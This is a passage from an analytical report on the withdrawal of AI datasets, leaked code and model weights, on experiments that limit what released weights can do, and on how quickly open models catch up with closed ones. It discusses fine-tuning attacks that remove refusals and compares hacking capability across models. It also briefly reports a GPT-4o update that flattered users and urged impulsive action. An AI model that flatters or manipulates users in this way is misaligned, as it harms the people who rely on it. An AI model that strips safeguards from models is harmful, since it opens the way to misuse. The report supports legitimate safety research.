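Scaling up from the sample gives about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in a year. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they can't have found every derivative. But some of the research may have begun, or already been under review, before the withdrawals. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and appeared after June 2019.

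Duke almost completely succeeded in withdrawing the original dataset. Peng and colleagues found nowhere that still offered it, and only one paper in the 2020 sample used it. But this changed little, because most researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version that other researchers had made for testing whether software can recognise the same person on different cameras. That version remained available for download. The sample included 79 uses of it before 2020, compared with 13 of the original, and it accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020. The withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M was less successful. Third-party sites still offered the original, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it.

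Taking down the websites even weakened some of the creators' remaining control. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution, but it disappeared with the dataset's page, and Peng and colleagues could find it only in an archived copy. Of 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset, three carried the non-commercial condition. Withdrawal can also hinder research into harm. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who study the politics of training data and argue that researchers need to be able to examine datasets that have shaped systems in everyday use.

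Neither website explained the withdrawal or asked people to stop using the data. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the university's student newspaper for breaking the rules of the ethics review, and Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over." Some users asked on internet forums where they could still get a copy. One, who was writing a thesis, said that every paper on their research problem used DukeMTMC.

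Creators often withdraw datasets without saying why. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which the creators did not explain. Luccioni and Corry (2022) argue that removed datasets stay in use partly because records of when and why they were removed are poor.

The creators of Tiny Images gave a clearer notice in 2020, when they asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. It held 80 million very small pictures, sorted into more than 50,000 categories by an automated procedure that had given some of them racist and misogynistic labels. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that the creators decided against repairing the set because it was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to find every offensive item. More than 1,700 papers had cited it by the time they withdrew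 it. *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases* points out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard test sets for image recognition, came from the same pictures, though its writers knew of no bias in those two sets. Peng and colleagues praise the clearer notice, but they didn't count later use of Tiny Images, so we can't tell from their work whether the notice reduced it.

People would probably be more likely to follow an instruction to stop using a dataset if it came from somebody who could enforce it. Peng and colleagues suggest that conferences ask authors whether any dataset they used has been retracted, and NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, now has a page about deprecated datasets. Pressure from conferences could influence academics, who need to publish, but it would not affect a company that uses the data privately.

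### The withdrawal and repair of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of more than five billion web images and their captions. Its non-profit publisher, LAION, withdrew it in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it linked to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008. LAION asked users to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, according to Heise's *RE-LAION-5B*. It then worked with child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers to find the links, and removed 2,236 of them. LAION (2024) announced the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

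Unlike the creators of the face datasets, LAION gave a reason, asked for deletion, and eventually offered a replacement that served the same purpose. It couldn't change the datasets that others had built from LAION-5B, but The Decoder reports that their creators could use information in the new release to remove the entries LAION had removed. Doing so was voluntary, and they had to wait eight months for the information.

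It also helped that LAION distributed only links to images, not the images themselves. When a website deletes a picture, the link to it stops working in every copy of the dataset, including copies whose owners have never heard of the problem. LAION thought many of the links it removed were probably already dead, because child protection organisations had been getting known material taken off the web. Of all these cases, this came closest to a recall of a dataset, though website owners carried it out rather than LAION. Deleting a picture from a website did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

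Removing illegal links from LAION-5B did not change the models already trained on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of three image generators, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, had trained them on parts of LAION-5B. The paper also describes CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both came from the same web archive. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024, two months after LAION released its cleaned index. The overlap doesn't prove that CommonPool contained the same illegal links, but anyone worried about material from that archive had more than one dataset to deal with.

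### Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and then had to try to withdraw it. An update included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the code, about 512,000 lines. The leak revealed some unannounced features and how the program directs the underlying model, but it didn't include the model's weights. Anthropic could stop supplying the update, but within hours people had copied the code to GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

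After Anthropic sent a copyright notice, GitHub disabled an entire network of forks (linked copies of a project), about 8,100 repositories in all. According to its published record of the notice, GitHub did this because Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed its copyright. Many of the disabled repositories were forks of one that Anthropic itself had made public, and they contained no leaked code. After their owners complained, Anthropic said it had not intended to go so far and limited the notice to one repository and 96 forks.

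By then a developer had used AI tools to rewrite the program in a different programming language. Copyright protects the text of a program but not what the program does, so Anthropic's notices didn't cover the rewrite. It is less clear whether someone may lawfully produce a rewrite while working from the leaked original. Taking down the exact text used to give real protection because rewriting a large program took so long, but AI tools have made rewriting quick.

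Anthropic's recall was partial: it ended its own supply and disabled some copies on one site. Thousands of removals were mistaken because it acted quickly against copies that had no reliable label. To disable every copy, a company would have to search for matching text everywhere, including on private computers, and it would still miss any version with no matching text.

### Weights

The leak of Meta's language model LLaMA was an early test of whether a developer could contain leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum through a file-sharing network. Meta sent removal requests to hosting sites, which took down some copies and at least one program for downloading them, but the weights continued to circulate.

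Meta never recovered the leaked LLaMA weights, but it's hard to say what difference that made. In July 2023 it published a better model, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use, so people who wanted a capable model had a legal alternative to the leaked one. The leak's added effect was therefore mostly limited to the preceding period of about five months, when hobbyists and academics built on weights that many of them had no permission to use. That effect may have been large, since several well-known early open models started from LLaMA.

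A host can also withdraw models against their makers' wishes. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share models for generating images, banned models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on another platform, so the people they depicted faced much the same problem as before. Such models are usually small add-ons to a larger image model, which makes them easy to store and quick to move. A count of copies doesn't measure use, though, and the ban may still have stopped people who would have tried a model they came across while browsing but wouldn't look for it elsewhere.

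Copies can also accumulate before anyone tries to remove the original. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports an average of 2.4 repackaged copies of each open-weight model modified to remove its safeguards.

Like Microsoft with VibeVoice, Meta and Civitai could end supply at their own addresses but could not stop copies circulating elsewhere.

### Hosted models and what customers keep

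A company that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it far more effectively. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. After that, nobody could use the faulty version, including users who had liked the flattery.

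The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was just as complete for the 19 days it lasted. OpenAI had acted on its own judgement and Anthropic under a legal order, but the technical step was equally simple. OpenAI's users lost a four-day-old version and got back one they knew, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a model they may have planned work around, even if the order didn't apply to them.

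This sort of disruption can lead a company to reverse a withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but many users objected so strongly that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. OpenAI had the technical means to withdraw the model, but it gave way because people had grown attached to it in a little over a year. That attachment is much like the obstacle Collingridge had in mind.

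Even after a company completely withdraws a model, developers can still train another one to imitate the answers that customers already have. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's model text-davinci-003. They used them to train the smallest LLaMA model and called the result Alpaca. About a week later they closed its public demonstration, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but left the examples online. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but developers can still train new models on those examples.

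Models trained to imitate another model's answers are often less capable than they look. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters because they had picked up ChatGPT's style, but they hardly improved on tasks that the saved answers didn't cover. This limits what someone can copy from a few thousand conversations, but the finding is less reassuring about a developer who can collect millions of answers on the tasks that matter most and train a large model on them.

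In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model. If the accusation is right, closing the accounts stopped further collection but didn't recover the answers already collected. A rival could train a model on those answers and publish its weights, which would put some of Claude's capabilities beyond anyone's control even though Anthropic had kept Claude's own weights private.

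### Withdrawals that reduced use

Most of these cases became known because something went wrong, which makes withdrawal look less effective than it may be. If a researcher quietly removes a dataset that few people downloaded, journalists have no story and there is little for anyone to count. Peng and colleagues looked at 54 datasets of faces and people and chose DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M because they were the most cited of the retracted ones. That made sense for measuring harm, but the most cited datasets are also likely to have the most copies and derivatives.

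Obscure releases can vanish without anyone trying to suppress them. Peng and colleagues looked for 38 datasets, mostly derivatives of the three they studied in detail, and couldn't find 3 of the 38 anywhere. None of the 38 was in a shared repository like those other sciences use to preserve data. Withdrawing a little-known dataset early might therefore remove it completely, because nobody else has kept a copy.

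There is weak evidence that even MS-Celeb-1M eventually fell out of use. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier study that found 21 GitHub projects using it after its withdrawal, and reports finding only four in December 2022. But the two searches used different methods. The later one relied on a general web search after a search of GitHub itself found no machine learning systems using the dataset, so it may have missed projects that still existed. Researchers may also have moved on to newer datasets for reasons unrelated to the withdrawal.

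Use fell most clearly for retracted papers, the original DukeMTMC and the flattering version of GPT-4o. In the last two cases, users had a substitute, and how much the withdrawal achieved depended on what it was. Researchers could easily give up the original DukeMTMC because they had a cropped version of the same footage, so its near-disappearance did little for the people who had been filmed. GPT-4o's users went back to a version without the fault, so less use of the faulty version did mean less harm.

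A publisher who can't recall copies may therefore do best to offer a replacement that lacks the problem, as LAION did, and to do so before people settle on a derivative that still has it. This won't deter anyone who wants the release because of the problem, such as someone looking for a model without safeguards. It is reasonable to guess that a replacement would work for everyone else. To test this, somebody would have to compare the use of withdrawn datasets and models with the use of similar ones that stayed up, as Furman and colleagues did for papers.

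## Experiments on limiting what released weights can do

A publisher can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, but can limit the model's abilities beforehand. If a model can't help someone make a pathogen, it matters much less who has a copy. But anyone with the weights can train them further, so a built-in limit has to survive training by people who want to remove it. Researchers test such limits by trying to remove them themselves.

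### Safeguards added after training

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. This mostly leaves the underlying abilities in place. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive further training, but tested them with different attacks and measures, so the results were hard to compare.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight language models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. The team altered each model in nine ways, some innocent and some hostile, and looked for the settings that did the most damage. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. They counted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%, because a compliant but incompetent model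 is not much use to an attacker.

In the worst case, every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (single updates to the weights). When other teams attacked the defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps. A business may also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it adapts the model to its own documents.

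These results are about refusals. They don't tell us what happens if a model never learned the dangerous material in the first place.

### Filtering the training data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Filtering means removing text on a dangerous subject before that stage begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried it on biology related to biological weapons. Their full procedure has four steps:

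1. Collect examples of the unwanted material, here 24,453 documents, and have a language model draw up a list of telltale terms from them.
2. Search every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two pass without further checks, which was the case for about 92% of them.
3. Have a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, score the remaining documents.
4. Discard the documents that score above a threshold, and train a model from scratch on the rest.

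The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team used the classifier sparingly because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of training, they discarded every document the term list caught, which was 8.4% of the total. For the final part, they compared two versions. One discarded every document the list caught (9.4%), while the other used the classifier to restore harmless documents and discarded 5.0%.

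O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, so they also used a stricter version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. They saw no decline in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

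The effect also lasted through further training. The team trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

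The filtered models regained much of the missing ability when the team gave them a relevant scientific abstract, and they could answer questions about it well. An added safeguard made this harder, but no combination of defences held up against both further training and supplied text. This weakness matters less than it may seem if the text is easy to find, because an attacker who can find it can also read it, but it matters more if the attacker couldn't have understood the text without help.

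It's unclear whether 10,000 steps is enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't much in absolute terms, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. The public questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But they didn't test how much data an attacker would need.

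The models were also small, weren't trained as chatbots, and learned so little biology that even the unfiltered one got only half the public questions right. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. Anthropic has tried a similar method, scoring each document for harmfulness and removing those above a threshold, and found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well filtering would hold up in a leading model that attackers can retrain.

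### Forecasting what others will do to a model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to predict how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with refusals removed.

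OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that the work was meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger precautions. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

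The forecast assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. For comparison, the team used OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged below High, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
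|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Clearly ahead on one, level or slightly ahead on the others |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About level on average | About 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking contests and simulated networks | Level or behind | No comparison |

In the simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it got hints. In biology, the modified model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

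The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same extra training. For the comparison with o3, they used a version that rarely refused biology requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards. But OpenAI could repair or switch off o3 if someone did that, so an open model isn't equally safe just because it scores no higher.

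The team also lists ways a real attacker might do better, such as using more varied data, using better supporting software, or further pretraining the model on the material that OpenAI had filtered out. It shares Bengio and colleagues' concern that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran its own worst-case training study before it published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it also used internal tests and four outside organisations, and concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This comparison with existing models, like OpenAI's second question, concerns the marginal effect of a release.

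### Separating dangerous ability from general ability

Ideally, a developer could remove a model's dangerous abilities and publish the rest. Thinking Machines Lab says it is researching how to do this, particularly for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and that it also plans to release models in stages. In July 2026 it called removing abilities "an active research question rather than an established solution."

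Filtering training data is most promising for specialised knowledge, because that knowledge comes from relatively few documents and a model can't easily make up for a missing laboratory fact. O'Brien and colleagues contrast it with tendencies such as producing abusive text, which don't require precise facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs examples of such behaviour to learn to avoid it.

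Even for biology, the effect of filtering depends on how thoroughly the developer does it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had no such cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. Most facts in a dataset probably still appear in the half that remains. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the data.

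Programming is a harder case. The modified gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. These faults have little to do with security, and fixing them would make it better at both programming and hacking. The knowledge overlaps too, because repairing a flaw in a program requires understanding it much as an attacker does. A developer could filter out guides to breaking into computers, but filtering out everything that teaches a model to find bugs would ruin it for its main customers.

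The skills useful to attackers and defenders may not overlap completely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests that detecting attacks and hardening systems might favour defenders, while exploiting flaws and evading detection favour attackers. The company offers researchers credits to train a model on defensive skills and measure how much each side gains. It also asks whether any gap would last once an attacker tried to close it.

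A newer method puts each dangerous subject in its own removable part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. When the model trained on virology, for instance, most of the updates went to the virology module. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering it out of the training data, and the removal held up well against further training meant to restore it. One training run could produce several versions of the model, whereas filtering needs a new run for each. In principle, a developer could publish the weights without the modules and keep the complete model for vetted customers.

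Including cybersecurity doesn't settle the worry about programming, because the team measured how well a model predicts text on each subject, not whether it can break into a computer system. A model could become worse at predicting articles about security and still be good at finding bugs. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bigger models lost more relative to an unrestricted model of the same size, but they were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. If this holds for larger models, a large model with its virology module deleted could still do better at virology than a small one that kept it.

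### Tracing and disabling copies

Watermarks in the weights and other provenance methods identify a copy of a model but don't disable it. A hosting site that used them to check uploads could recognise a banned model under a new name. Such checks might have slowed the movement of models from Civitai to another platform, if that platform had been willing to run them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. People can defeat them with some effort, but they are still useful, and the institute thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that marks meant to label a model's output are unreliable once people run the model on their own machines.

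An expiry date written in the file wouldn't disable a copy either, because anyone with full control of their computer could run the file anyway. For weights to expire or be revocable, the hardware would have to block them from running without current permission. For example, a publisher might distribute encrypted weights with a key that only a sealed part of the chip can use and that stops working unless the publisher renews it. Every recipient would need such a chip, and the chip would have to prevent anyone from extracting the decrypted weights, because a single extraction would produce an ordinary copy that never expires. Recipients would also lose much of what makes open weights attractive, since they could no longer use the model on any machine they liked or count on having it next year.

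### Attackers with better methods

All these experiments test a model against attacks that the researchers thought of and had the resources to run. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but failed attacks prove much less, because someone else may find a better one. O'Brien and colleagues say this about their own results and expect that other attacks could get more out of their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe."

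OpenAI stated what kind of attacker it assumed, which lets readers see when the assumption goes out of date. A budget of millions of dollars may pay for a dangerous modification in 2028 that it couldn't in 2025, and better tools may automate part of the process. If a later test reveals a new risk, the publisher of open weights can't tighten the safeguards on copies already in circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that test results trigger precautions at a lower level of capability for open models than for hosted ones.

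The right size for that margin depends partly on the safeguard. If a model contains dangerous knowledge but is trained to refuse requests for it, one clever technique may be enough to extract all of it. If the knowledge was never in the model, an attacker also needs data, because the knowledge has to be found elsewhere and added. Filtering the training data is therefore probably safer against unknown methods, at least for subjects like virology, though the protection will weaken as the missing material becomes easier to find and add.

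## How long withholding delays others

A developer who can't make a model safe to publish can still keep it private, but others will usually build an equivalent eventually. The time between a capability's first appearance and its reproduction by others, called replication lag, limits how long withholding can prevent misuse and how long defenders have to prepare.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, a researcher has to choose a capability, decide what counts as equivalent to it, and date both its first appearance and the first equivalent that others could obtain. Each choice can change the answer by months.

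Most recent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when an open model with no higher a score had its weights published. The scores come from an index of benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so open models were by then 93 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

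A laboratory deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long others will take to match that particular model, which can differ greatly from how far behind open models are at a given time. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, finally doing so with Llama 3.1 405B. People who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-4 therefore waited about 16 months, even though open models were only ten weeks behind by Raschka's method when the wait ended.

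Counting forward from the closed model until someone matches it is the better way to judge what withholding achieves. But this gives no figure for models that nobody has matched yet, which are the ones people most want to know about.

### The spread of GPT-3

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private. Ben Cottier's 2022 study, *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, traced how similar models spread. How long that took depends on whether one counts other developers, researchers or the public. The AI lab DeepMind had trained a comparable model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the paper, but did not announce it for another year. Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate replica, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. About two months later, BigScience, an international research collaboration, published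 BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download.

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of expertise. Other groups could learn much of the method from OpenAI's paper, but they still had to pay for the training and keep it running. Meta's team reported that hardware failures forced them to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in about two months.

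### Current estimates

Open models have since moved much closer to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts their average lag at three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months for January to late May 2026.

These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It counted the days since that date and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the lag would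 be six months if the best estimate of the open model's score had to be higher than the closed model's.

Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or about five points in four months. But the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. A gain of 8 points takes a little over six months at that rate, which agrees with the stricter test. So open models took roughly four months to reach a level where they might have caught up, and six months to reach one where they probably had.

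*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months at hacking. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

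Barry and Raschka give newer values. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka covers models up to December 2026, including Ergo, an open model from Amazon.

| Measure | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
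| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber version of Epoch's index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days at release |

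The figures vary partly because of when the lag is measured. An open model's lag behind the frontier is smallest on the day it is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch's averages include the days after release, while the last two rows don't.

The delay also depends on the subject. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, but similar in hacking to one from four months earlier. Closed models seem harder to match on long tasks than on short ones, though AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. Barry used a different model and different tests, so his higher figure doesn't show that open models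 fell further behind after July.

### What counts as equivalent

How far open models lag behind closed ones in a dangerous capability can depend almost entirely on how success is defined. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a July 2026 open model from Moonshot AI, completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Open models had therefore caught up by July if one success is enough, but not if a model must succeed more than half the time. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in about 20.

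GLM-5.3 came out the following month, and its results were just as mixed. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the developer's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of detecting vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was then about two months old. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. So GLM-5.3 was about two months behind at finding flaws but had not yet caught up at exploiting them.

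GLM-5.3 did roughly match an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so this is a rare case where we can measure how long others took to match a model that its developer deliberately withheld. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat that advance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, so it has some reason to stress the similarity. If the comparison is fair, the lag was four or five months.

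The delay was much shorter for rival developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen. Anthropic's restrictions therefore did little to keep this level of ability from other leading companies. They may still have delayed the point at which anyone could run such a model without a provider monitoring its use.

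### How others catch up

These lags combine several ways of catching up, and withholding weights blocks only some of them.

Published methods mainly help groups that already have money and engineers, such as those that replicated GPT-3. A laboratory can withhold this help by publishing less.

Withholding a paper does not stop staff who change jobs from taking unpublished knowledge with them, including knowledge of which approaches failed. Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

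Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same model without paying to train it. Theft could also make published estimates of how long others take to catch up misleading, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and no benchmark would show when the theft happened.

**Training on a rival's outputs**, or distillation, requires access to those outputs, so a company can limit it by restricting who may use its model. People disagree about how capable a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. By contrast, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by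 a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at building attacks.

Independent discovery is likely when several laboratories work on similar problems with similar hardware. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are probably an example, since they appeared too close together for either company to have copied the other's finished model.

A single model may draw on all of these, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. But the mix matters for predicting the lag, and one year's lag is not a reliable guide to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, reports that tighter controls on renting advanced chips and better defences against distillation could widen Chinese models' lag to about nine months, from between three and six. The 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December doesn't show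 this yet, though restrictions on training would take time to affect released models.

### The news that something works

Even if a laboratory keeps its method secret, announcing a result helps rivals by showing them that the result is possible. Suppose a rival is considering a project that costs $100 million and would bring in $300 million if it worked. If the rival thinks it has a 20% chance of success, the project loses $40 million on average and isn't worth trying. If the laboratory's announcement raises that chance to 90%, the project gains $170 million on average and becomes worth funding, even though the rival has learned nothing about how to do the work.

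An announcement may also give others a rough idea of what to try. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish its training method. But it said that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time to think. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. We can't tell how much the announcement helped, because DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

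A laboratory could avoid giving this information away by hiding the result as well, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. But this would be hard for a company that needs customers and investors, and it would leave defenders with no warning. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic could have given those defenders access privately, but everyone else would then have had no reason to prepare. Anthropic warned them by announcing the model, which also showed its rivals what was possible.

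### The delay for a particular attacker or defender

A particular person may face a delay longer or shorter than the lag between two models. Commey assumed average waits of more than a year, which could be right even if open models are only four months behind, because a group must also find the money, hardware and skill to use one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less. Someone with one home computer may therefore wait much longer than someone who can rent a data centre, while a state that steals the weights may hardly wait at all.

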